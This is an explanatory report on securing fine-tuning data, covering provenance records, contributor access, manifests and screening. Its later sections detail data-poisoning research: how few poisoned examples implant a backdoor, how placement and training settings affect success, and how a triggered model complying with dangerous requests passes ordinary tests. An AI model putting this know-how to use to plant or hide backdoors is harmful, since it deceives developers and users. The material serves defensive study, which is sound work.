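# Security review of fine-tuning data: provenance records, contributor access and screening before a training run

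## How a fine-tuning dataset is assembled and who can change it

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to change how it behaves. Before fine-tuning, a model can plausibly continue almost any passage of text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers teach it to do so with examples from contractors, volunteers, users, outside suppliers and, increasingly, other models. Before training starts, security reviewers check where each example came from, who could have changed it, and whether any of the data looks out of place.

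Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with the data used earlier in training, but they are still large. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models built mainly by Swiss public institutions. The smaller model was trained on about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments, and their equivalents for images and sound) before fine-tuning, which added roughly 159 billion, less than one per cent of that amount. The text part of the fine-tuning data alone contains 3,707,851 examples. Reading one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take one person about three and a half years.

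Fine-tuning uses two kinds of data. One kind is pairs of an instruction and the response the model should give. For example, the instruction might be "Make this note to my landlord polite but firm: heating off four days, fix it", and the response "Dear Mr Hale, the heating in my flat has been off since Monday. Could you tell me by tomorrow when an engineer will come?" Training makes the model more likely to give this response to this instruction.

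Preference data records which of two or more answers a person judged better. For example, a record might contain the question "Should I install the update my phone keeps offering?", answer A ("Yes, updates often close security holes"), answer B ("No, updates only slow phones down") and the label "A". The developer uses many such records to train the model towards the preferred answers. Anyone who changes the label to "B" makes this record favour the worse answer without editing the question or either answer.

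*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the recipe of Olmo 3, an open model, with 2.1 million instruction examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs. Often no person judges which answer in a pair is better. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs in which the developers matched one model's answer with a deliberately worse one and labelled the better answer as preferred.

### From the writer to the training run

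Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from developers who publish their data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found that the reports it examined on Google's Gemini models neither gave the volume of human preference data nor mentioned filtering. A single example, such as the letter to the landlord, is therefore easiest to trace through open projects, though a commercial laboratory may handle some steps differently.

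Some fine-tuning examples start with a contractor who signs in to a supplier's website and writes both the request and the reply. Until she submits an example, she or anyone with her password can add to it, alter it or delete it. Other contractors start from existing material. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* quotes Khan, a former xAI worker who corrected the output of its Grok model and described the job as "being an editor of a robot". OpenAI has asked contractors to upload files from their past or current jobs together with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a Wired report. The manager's instruction and the contractor's file then form an instruction and response pair, possibly without the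 manager's knowledge. The contractors also had a tool for removing confidential details, so they could alter the files before uploading them.

The supplier then checks the letter's quality. A reviewer can typically approve the letter, correct it, send it back or reject it, and an administrator of the supplier's database can do the same to every letter in it. How closely the supplier checks depends on the size of the workforce. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) describes a little over 50 annotators on employment contracts, with four weeks of training and senior reviewers who held doctorates. With larger and looser crowds, the supplier needs gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer mixed in unannounced. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) describes hiding two of these among each annotator's questions, adding two open attention checks,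 and keeping only the work of people who passed all four.

They also set a contributor cap, allowing no annotator to supply more than 5% of all annotations, to stop one person's opinions from weighing too heavily. As a security measure, this cap would be far too high for a large dataset. In one Olmo 3 training set of roughly 2.27 million examples, 5% is more than 113,000 examples, and an attacker needs only a tiny fraction of that.

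The supplier delivers the letter as one line in a large file. The contractor can usually no longer access it, but the supplier's export staff can, as can the developer's staff who receive the file and anyone who controls the connection or storage along the way. Any of them could add, change or drop lines. *Development-time threats*, part of the AI guidance published by the software-security non-profit OWASP, lists the supplier, the transfer and the storage as places where an attacker can change training data, and adds that insiders can carry out several of these attacks.

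The usual protection is a manifest, which lists every file or example with its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the content does, so a manifest reveals only changes made after the hashes were computed. If an intruder edits a file on Monday and the supplier computes the hashes on Tuesday, the edited version will pass every later check. Some datasets contain only web addresses, and OWASP gives the image collection LAION-400M as an example. The content at an address can change after a reviewer has looked at it, and a manifest won't reveal this unless the developer also stores a hash of the content itself.

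In the open projects, developers make the heaviest edits during cleaning. Xu and colleagues found that a public safety dataset refused harmless requests and sometimes answered dangerous ones, so they had one model rewrite the responses and another check them. In a second public dataset, EuroBlocks, some answers contained the name of a different model, EuroLLM, and the team used three other models to regenerate responses. The team also removed 950,544 calculator annotations and added descriptions of software tools to 131,557 conversations that never use a tool.

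These cleaning steps all had a sensible purpose, but they can leave the landlord letter with the contractor's identifier still attached to both the contractor's request and a reply written by a model. The hash recorded at delivery also no longer matches, so the developer needs a new manifest and a record of what each script changed. The engineers who run the scripts can add, alter or delete any number of examples at once, and whoever controls a model that does the rewriting can alter examples indirectly.

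At the mixing stage, engineers decide how much weight to give each source. The Olmo 3 team trained trial models on a base set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from each category, and kept at least part of every dataset it tested. Some prompts appear as many as 16 times with different answers, so a bad prompt among them would gain weight without further effort by its author. The team also deleted examples that overlapped with its benchmarks. After training the smaller model and before training the larger one, it removed irrelevant prompts and answers in which the assistant claimed to be another model, and the total fell from 2,268,468 to 2,253,916. Anyone investigating a fault later would need to know which version of the dataset each model was trained on.

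Before training, software converts the text into tokens, stored as numbers. Xu and colleagues convert their data in advance and reuse the converted files in later runs. A person with write access to these files can change the letter after the last human review, and a reviewer who opened the file would see only numbers. Once training ends, deleting the letter from the dataset does not change the model. OWASP likewise notes that data quality checks cannot be applied retroactively to a trained model.

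### Who the contributors are

A contributor is any person or account whose text, labels or votes can enter the training set. Paid contractors are the most familiar kind. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 of them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises reporting by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. There may be two companies between the developer and a contractor. Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT* reports that the supplier Mercor organises the rating of real ChatGPT conversations through a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles. Someone at one of those firms presumably knows who a given rater is, but OpenAI may not be able to find out quickly.

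Volunteers write for projects such as OpenAssistant and Aya without pay or an employment contract, so a developer has less information about who is behind an account. OpenAssistant supplied 6,800 prompts and Aya supplied 98,597 to the training set for the smaller *Olmo 3* reasoning model.

Users contribute by chatting or voting, sometimes without thinking much about it. Consumer ChatGPT plans allow training on conversations unless the user opts out, International Business Times reports, while Anthropic told 404 Media that people rate real conversations only if the user has switched on the relevant setting. The Olmo 3 set includes 83,054 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of user conversations with a chatbot. What a user controls depends on the channel. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) separates direct submission, where the contributor can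 write both instruction and response, from hosted interaction, where the contributor writes the instruction and the company's own model writes the response. In hosted interaction, the user can still steer what the model writes, while a user who only votes controls the label.

The publisher of a public dataset can change a whole source by releasing a new version. Developers rely heavily on these datasets. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes combining two public preference collections from the Tülu 3 project, then removing duplicates and harmful content. Public datasets also include data from one another. One entry of 7,028 examples in the Apertus source list is labeled "OLMo2 OASST1 (Tulu-3)", apparently because the messages came from OpenAssistant's volunteers and passed through two other projects' collections before reaching Apertus. If a developer records the origin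 of such a message only as "public dataset", the record covers its most recent source but not the volunteer who wrote it.

Models also generate some of the data. For the Olmo 3 reasoning set, DeepSeek R1 wrote the responses to the WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya prompts, so users and volunteers supplied about 8% of the prompts in that set and none of the answers to them. Regenerating the answers gives some protection because it removes anything malicious that a contributor put in the originals, although the contributor's prompts remain. The generating model's own faults can also carry over into the data, much as EuroLLM's name did in EuroBlocks.

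### Carelessness, tampering and theft

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. If the change affects the model's behaviour in ordinary use, OWASP calls it sabotage and considers it relatively easy to detect. The attacker may instead plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Backdoors are harder to find because developers mostly test a model on normal inputs, which do not contain the trigger.

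Careless work is far more common than deliberate corruption of the data. For example, a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answer, or a dataset's author forgets to remove another model's name. OWASP places accidental false data outside the scope of security. That definition is reasonable but hard for a reviewer to apply, because the reviewer sees the example and not the motive. International Business Times quotes a contractor for several AI firms who admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst. The random choices were careless, but choosing the worst answers was deliberate corruption. It is a borderline case of poisoning because the contractor apparently had no particular model behaviour in mind. A reviewer could not distinguish a random choice from a deliberately bad one in a single preference record.

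Random errors and malicious changes differ more across many records. Random errors are scattered, and gold questions, duplicate checks and format checks will catch a fair share of them. But an attacker can study those checks and submit examples that pass. OWASP therefore treats standard quality control as some help against malicious changes, but not enough by itself.

A thief who copies a dataset leaves every example unchanged, so inspecting the text will not reveal the theft. Preventing theft depends on access control, encryption and the supplier's own security, and a review just before training comes too late to help. A reviewer can still ask whether the thief was also able to write to the files, a question the breach at Mercor raises, and then compare the files with a manifest that predates the intrusion.

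An attacker can also tamper with a dataset to steal other contributors' data. Furukawa and Oprea added poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set so that the finished model would reveal questions written by other contributors. In one test, this raised the share of training questions they could recover almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%. Catching the poisoned examples before training would have prevented that increase.

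A review before training can address tampering and a good deal of careless work, mainly through three controls. Provenance records show who or what made each example, when it was made, which source it came through, and what changed afterwards, so a reviewer who finds one bad example can look for others with the same origin. Contributor limits restrict how much any one account can submit and who can edit or delete other people's work. Screening is automated or human checking of the data itself for examples that should not be there.

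## Why datasets get less security review than code

Software teams have used similar controls on code for years. When an engineer changes a program, the team's tools usually record who made the change, show a colleague which lines differ, run tests and keep the previous version. A fine-tuning dataset can change a product just as much, but teams often train on one after only some of these checks.

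### A code change and a data delivery

When an engineer changes twelve lines of a company's login software under her own account, the version-control system, which stores every past state of the code, records her name with the change. If a supplier delivers 40,000 fine-tuning examples, the delivery carries the supplier's name, but several hundred people may have written the examples. A developer can ask the supplier to include a contributor identifier with each example, but with public datasets there may be nobody to ask. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that audits datasets, found attribution and licensing problems across widely used collections.

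A named author also gives reviewers something to check besides the text. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed meeting in September 2025, where ten practitioners from eight companies discussed the security of software supply chains, meaning the outside code and tools that go into a product. Participants suggested watching for code submitted at unusual times or a sudden change in an author's cryptographic keys. A data team could look for similar patterns among contributors, but only if the supplier passes on records of accounts and submission times.

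A code reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, in a view called a diff. Software can also produce a diff of two versions of a dataset, and sometimes it is short enough to read. The Olmo 3 team's clean-up before training its larger model shrank the dataset by 14,552 examples, and one person could read that many in about five working days at ten seconds each. A first delivery has no earlier version to compare with, so if it contains 40,000 examples, the reviewer would have to read them all, which would take about 14 working days.

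Programmers can often work out what a line of code does by reading it, but reading training examples doesn't tell a reviewer what they will do to the model. Participants at a 2025 meeting proposed making code review easier still with diffs that show what a software package has gained the ability to do, such as opening files or using the network. An equivalent for data would have to list changes in the trained model's behaviour, and nobody can produce that list without training a model.

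Many software teams require a second person to approve a code change. Data suppliers often have reviewers too, but those reviewers mainly judge whether an answer is good. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy the feedback data that shapes a model, but the recommendation doesn't show how many teams do so.

Code review also has weaknesses. The practitioners told Rahman and colleagues that it is very hard to tell from a single change whether the author was malicious or made a mistake, and that an attacker can also manipulate the reviewer. Outside code gets even less attention. Developers choose most components themselves, and security staff step in only when a scanning tool flags a concern. A purchased dataset is more like a downloaded component than like the company's own code, so part of the gap in review between code and data may be a gap between a company's own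 work and what it brings in from outside.

Datasets are harder to test automatically than code. Software teams can check after every change that a login program still rejects a wrong password. Data teams can automatically check format, duplicates and overlap with benchmarks, but these checks don't show how a model trained on the examples will behave. The Olmo 3 team came closer by training trial models on different mixtures, although it was choosing data for performance. Typical evaluations of a trained model can also miss a backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

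If a change to login code goes wrong, the team can restore the previous version, often within minutes. A data team that kept its old files can restore a dataset just as quickly, but if a model has already been trained on the bad data, the team also has to return to an earlier model or train again.

Security tools for software have only started to cover these differences. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, and Sigstore, a system for signing software, are both widely used, but *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes them as largely overlooking where data came from. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives structural reasons why the usual defences fall short, including that training is not fully repeatable and that an AI component can have several parents.

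Practitioners seem to have taken up this subject recently. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) records that every participant at the previous year's meeting wanted the language model supply chain treated as a priority, while one suggested that tracking provenance was worth exploring. A year later, Rahman and colleagues still listed as a new idea that datasets and fine-tuning pipelines should be treated as supply-chain items, and called it "a significant new insight". The same participants were struggling to apply SLSA to ordinary software.

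### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the best-known early study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, seeking out both the developer who built the machine-learning models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

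Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes. Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, although poisoned data from a supplier would be both kinds of attack. The researchers suggest that respondents were thinking of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which began posting abuse within a day of its launch after learning from users' messages.

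Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), and described data as the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI". *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, Google Research's summary of the study, explains that data problems build up and lead to costly repairs later, in work such as cancer detection and loan allocation. The study concerned poor data rather than attackers, but a team that neglects data quality is unlikely to be checking for sabotage.

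More recent surveys suggest that security teams have become involved in AI, but that data poisoning is not their main worry. In summer 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. According to the resulting report, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), security teams lead the protection of AI in 53% of organisations. Data exposure was the top concern for 52% of respondents, and data poisoning for 10%.

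The 2020 and 2025 survey results are not evidence that concern about poisoning has collapsed, because Siva Kumar and colleagues listed only attacks on machine learning in 2020, while the 2025 respondents could also choose data exposure and regulatory compliance. Seventy percent of the 2025 respondents reported using GPT models, so many of them probably use models that other companies trained. For them, a leak of company documents is a more immediate danger than poisoning.

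Developers' discussions show a similar pattern. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) used a classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, then analysed a sample of 753 posts by hand. Insecure software dependencies came up in 24% of the posts, and fixes for dependencies and the wider supply chain in almost the same share. Data integrity problems came up in only 3.7%, or about 28 posts. The paper found just six solutions aimed specifically at data, all of which protected confidentiality, though a few posts about data integrity proposed general software fixes.

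These figures measure what developers in open projects discuss, which may differ from the threats they face. Developers post about a crash right away but might never post about a successful backdoor.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals about such attacks. Those with an education in security were more likely to be concerned (p = 0.017), but there was no significant link between concern and an education in machine learning (p = 0.101). This fits the idea that the people who build datasets are not the people who worry about attacks on them. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and some respondents were recruited at a cybersecurity conference. Ten of the 12 had also worked in machine learning, which left only two people without that experience for comparison.

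### Possible causes

The volume of data is the most obvious explanation, but only a partial one. The size of fine-tuning datasets is well documented, but the claim that it discourages security review is an inference. Size explains why nobody reads every example, but not why provenance records are missing, because a script can store contributor identifiers for three million examples as easily as for three thousand. Software teams also face more material than they can handle. Practitioners at the 2025 meeting still ran scanners despite a constant stream of alerts about vulnerable components.

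There is some evidence of unclear ownership. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, which covers the Cloud Security Alliance survey, describes responsibility for deploying AI as spread over several teams, with ownership still "in transition". Some of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed expected their machine-learning provider to take care of security. Neither source discusses purchased datasets, so the role of purchasing teams is an inference. Purchasing staff might agree the price and delivery date, the data team might check the quality of the answers, and the security team might check the supplier's login system, with each assuming that someone else has looked for tampering.

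People may also mistake quality checks for security checks. There is no evidence of this in the surveys, but there are signs of a related confusion, since many security professionals seem to equate data security with stopping data from getting out. That would explain why exposure outranked poisoning by five to one in the 2025 survey, and why all six data solutions that Nguyen and colleagues identified protected confidentiality. A company can encrypt a dataset, restrict who reads it and still train on a malicious example that was already there when the data arrived.

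Secrecy between supplier and customer may also weaken review, though this too is an inference. A supplier has commercial reasons not to reveal who its contractors are or how it checks them, and a developer may not want to reveal what it is training. Either would make it harder for the developer to trace an example to a person. The chain of companies between OpenAI and some of its raters is an example of how this could happen, but it is not evidence that secrecy led to weaker review.

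Rahman and colleagues report that pressure to release software makes it harder for teams to keep components up to date, and that several organisations have teams that focus on shipping quickly rather than fully understanding their code. Kakkad and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues, with 72 participants, which concluded that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security because they put functionality first. Deadlines probably leave less time for data review, but they also leave less time for code review, so they cannot by themselves explain why datasets get less review than code.

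Harm from bad data appears late and is hard to detect, which probably explains more of the difference. The delay and the difficulty of detection are documented. Their effect on the priority of data review is an inference, but the history of code security supports it. In July 2001 the CodeRed worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server software. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, as Siva Kumar and colleagues recount. Other companies adopted the practices that came out of this effort, and reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista.

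Software security teams could point to a visible disaster and a measured improvement, while people who want to review fine-tuning data have had less evidence to offer. Participants at the 2025 meeting said that demonstrating a real risk is often what persuades executives to pay for security.

### Is the risk large enough to justify the cost?

A company that knows the risks could still reasonably give fine-tuning data a low priority. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) that a defence makes sense only if it costs less than the damage from an attack multiplied by the attack's probability. Suppose a review costs $100,000 and a poisoned model would cost the company $20 million. The review pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of poisoning by at least half a percentage point. A company with no estimate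 of that chance might sensibly spend the money on protection against phishing instead.

Grosse and colleagues also found that attackers often have little access to training data. In their survey of 271 AI practitioners between April and July 2023, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Most of the poisoning research they compared this with assumed that an attacker could change 10 to 30% of the data, which was rare in practice. They suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why researchers have found few incidents.

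This is evidence for the sceptics, but the question covered only access to the final training data, and attackers can also tamper with data at its source. A respondent could truthfully answer "no access" while buying every label from a contractor. The percentages may also be the wrong measure, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset.

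One survey appears to weaken the sceptics' position, which would be strongest if no one had ever poisoned a production model through its fine-tuning contributors. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 26% of respondents' organisations had suffered such an attack. The figure comes from ISMS.online's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025), for which a market research firm polled 3,001 information security workers in the two countries. It is hard to interpret because respondents reported the attacks themselves and may have counted corrupted data of any kind, in any kind of system, so it does not establish that a contributor poisoned even one language model.

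Two better-described incidents come closer to a confirmed case of a contributor deliberately poisoning the fine-tuning data of a production model, but neither is one. Members of the public changed the behaviour of Tay, a deployed chatbot, through what they wrote to it, but unlike with a backdoor, its owners could see the result within a day. Nguyen and colleagues found a report that a version of Vicuna, an open chat model, had been fine-tuned on a badly processed dataset and then inserted unrequested web links that could lead to phishing sites. The fine-tuning data caused the harm in that case, but apparently through carelessness.

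Even a complete absence of confirmed cases would be weak reassurance, because attackers design backdoors to stay hidden and a company that found one would have reasons to keep quiet. Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but they describe the practical feasibility of such attacks as "less well studied".

There is more evidence about data from the open web. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* cites earlier work that put the cost at $60. These findings do not apply directly to contractors, because an attacker would have to get hired or take over a contractor's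 account, and might have to pass a supplier's quality checks. However, a contractor's work goes directly into the much smaller fine-tuning dataset.

Because the probability of deliberate poisoning is so uncertain, the effort each measure requires matters a great deal. Keeping contributor identifiers, hashes and old versions of the data takes little effort and helps a team trace careless work, which is common, so it is worth doing even if poisoning turns out to be very rare. Reading every example, or training extra models to test each delivery, takes far more time or computing and is hard to justify for most datasets without better evidence that contributors carry out such attacks.

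## How many poisoned examples are enough: the 2025 experiments

How much work a review takes depends partly on how many poisoned examples there might be. If a dataset of a million contains 20,000 of them, almost any sample of a few hundred will include some, but fifty could easily escape notice. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the data. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, for instance, describes fine-tuning datasets to which researchers added harmful examples, up to 2% of the total. In earlier work on pretraining, the much larger stage before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data.

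That assumption is comforting for anyone with a large dataset. Developers usually train bigger models on more text, and a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) might learn from 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of that text, an attacker would need to insert roughly 155,000 documents of typical length. A developer could also make poisoning harder just by adding clean data.

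In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published experiments that contradict this assumption. In their experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset.

### Instruction tuning in 2023

A 2023 paper had already given evidence that small numbers of poisoned examples could work in fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten tasks that involved judging whether a text was positive or toxic, with about 500 examples per task. They added 20 to 400 poisoned examples to five of the tasks, aiming to make the model judge a text favourably whenever it mentioned a chosen name.

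With 100 mislabelled poisoned examples, the model misjudged an average of 92.8% of the negative texts containing the name across thirteen tasks that were new to it. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The attack also worked with correctly labelled examples, which contain no error for a reviewer to spot. The model misjudged 55.6% of the texts with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. Wan and colleagues expect such examples to get past human annotators.

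A hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of this dataset, so the experiment could not show whether the number or the percentage mattered. Researchers have to hold the number of poisoned examples steady while changing the amount of clean data to tell which one matters. According to Souly and colleagues, none of the earlier fine-tuning studies they reviewed had done this.

Wan and colleagues found that poison did more damage when it was spread across more tasks. In a larger experiment with 756 training tasks, they used 756 poisoned examples to make the model's answers useless whenever the trigger name appeared. When they put all the poisoned examples in two tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. Spreading them over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. Each of those tasks had only 21 poisoned examples, so a reviewer looking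 for one obviously bad source might find nothing.

Removing some of the poisoned examples helps, but not in proportion to the effort. Wan and colleagues discarded the 6.3% of the data that a partly trained model predicted worst, which removed half of the 100 wrongly labelled examples. A model retrained on the remaining data still misjudged 35.2% of the negative texts containing the name.

### The pretraining result

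Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

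The threshold of 250 poisoned examples applies to one simple behaviour in pretraining. A reviewer of fine-tuning data should not use it, because the examples, the training settings and the planted behaviour are all likely to differ.

### The fine-tuning experiments

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that normally refuses dangerous requests. They tried to make it comply with such requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Each dataset mixed harmless instructions, dangerous requests followed by refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a dangerous request with the trigger received a harmful answer. Each had as many refusals as poisoned examples.

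The team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and tried different numbers of poisoned examples with each amount. They ran each combination five times and highlighted the median result, so that one unusual run would not skew the results.

With the poison shuffled at random among the other examples, a hundredfold increase in clean data had very little effect on the success rate. Souly and colleagues summarise the results in a fitted formula. If a dataset of N examples contains k poisoned ones, then

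success rate ≈ 0.86 ÷ N^x, where x = 0.86^k

The exponent x shrinks quickly as k grows. It is about 0.22 with 10 poisoned examples and 0.01 with 30, by which point the size of the dataset hardly matters. By this formula, an attacker who wants a 70% success rate needs 24 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 27 in a dataset of 100,000. If success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, the larger dataset would require 2,400.

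The formula is only a rough guide. Its result cannot exceed 86%, yet one of the poisoned models reached 96%. Souly and colleagues also warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula.

The team had fine-tuned that model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. The model complied with 96% of dangerous requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. When a request contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, the model refused 93% of the time. It would therefore have appeared safe to a tester who did not know the trigger.

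Ordinary benchmarks would not have helped either. On a test of easy science questions, the original Llama model scored 95% and the poisoned one 75%. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison scored only 50%, so a developer who compared the two fine-tuned models would have preferred the poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but implanting the backdoor took more poisoned examples than with Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish details of how the service trains models.

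The team also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a milder backdoor, which made it answer in German instead of English when the trigger was present. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. These figures come from fewer runs than the Llama results. The team ran most combinations two or three times, and many of those with 100,000 examples only once because of the cost.

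The number also depends on the developer's training settings. In datasets of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% attack success from 20 to 90. Shorter training can also weaken an attack. Wan and colleagues found that stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut their attack's success from 92.8% to 21.4%, but the model's ordinary accuracy was 4.5% lower.

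*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports similar counts from separate experiments, which added between 5 and 250 poisoned examples to datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, again with Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo. The trigger produced the planted reply almost every time once the dataset contained somewhere between 20 and 50 poisoned examples.

### Where the poison sits in the dataset

A model learns from examples in sequence, so their order can matter. In the Llama experiments, random shuffling gave the attacker the best results. Souly and colleagues also consider it the most realistic case.

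Poisoned examples placed at the end of training worked well when there were 100 or more, but 20 were too few. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples when less clean data came before them. It failed when the learning rate gradually fell during training, because the model was barely changing by the time it reached the poisoned examples.

The results for poison placed at the beginning of training are less clear. Souly and colleagues describe 20 examples as sufficient in their text, but call early poison mostly ineffective in their chart captions. They did find that training on enough clean data afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. This suggests a developer might gain some protection by training on the least trusted sources first, though these experiments did not test that as a defence.

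### How far the numbers carry over

All of these backdoors follow a simple rule, such as "comply if the trigger is present". In its account of the research, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

More complicated behaviour can require many more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer, run an unwanted command when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 documents, and one model with 4 billion parameters then ran the command on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4%. Both figures would be lower if the model had only one attempt at each prompt, because the researchers gave it 32 and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt worked.

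With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the backdoor was still weak. That result comes from a single run, and the total amount of data stayed the same throughout, so it does not settle whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour. A different type of trigger was far more effective, succeeding about 93% of the time when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

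The same model can be vulnerable to one backdoor and resistant to another. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor that made models misclassify text had a success rate at or near 100% in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was the model most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests. A reviewer therefore cannot take the number of poisoned examples used in one experiment and assume that any smaller number is harmless.

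Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned only two models, and the one whose size is public has 8 billion parameters, so their exact counts of poisoned examples may not apply to the much larger models companies now use.

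Further training on clean data is the best reason for optimism, but the evidence is mixed. In the Llama experiments where the poisoned examples came early in training, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Souly and colleagues also trained two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought the success rate below 30%, though not to zero. However, the team knew exactly which behaviour to correct, and a developer unaware of the backdoor would not.

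Hu and colleagues found that backdoors they planted during pretraining survived three further stages of clean training, including fine-tuning. The result may not hold for poison in the fine-tuning data, but it shows that a developer cannot rely on later training to remove whatever a review missed.

### What a spot check can find

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. That advantage disappears if nobody inspects the data. Anthropic also argues that getting access to training data has always been harder for attackers than producing enough examples, but a contractor or volunteer already has that access and could write 50 examples in a day or two, well within a 5% contributor cap.

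The simplest inspection is to read a random sample. Suppose a dataset of N examples contains k poisoned ones. A randomly chosen example is clean with probability 1 − k/N. If a reviewer reads m examples, the chance that every one is clean is about (1 − k/N)^m. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is therefore about

1 − (1 − k/N)^m

This is an approximation because the reviewer would not read the same example twice, but the error is negligible when the sample is a small part of the dataset.

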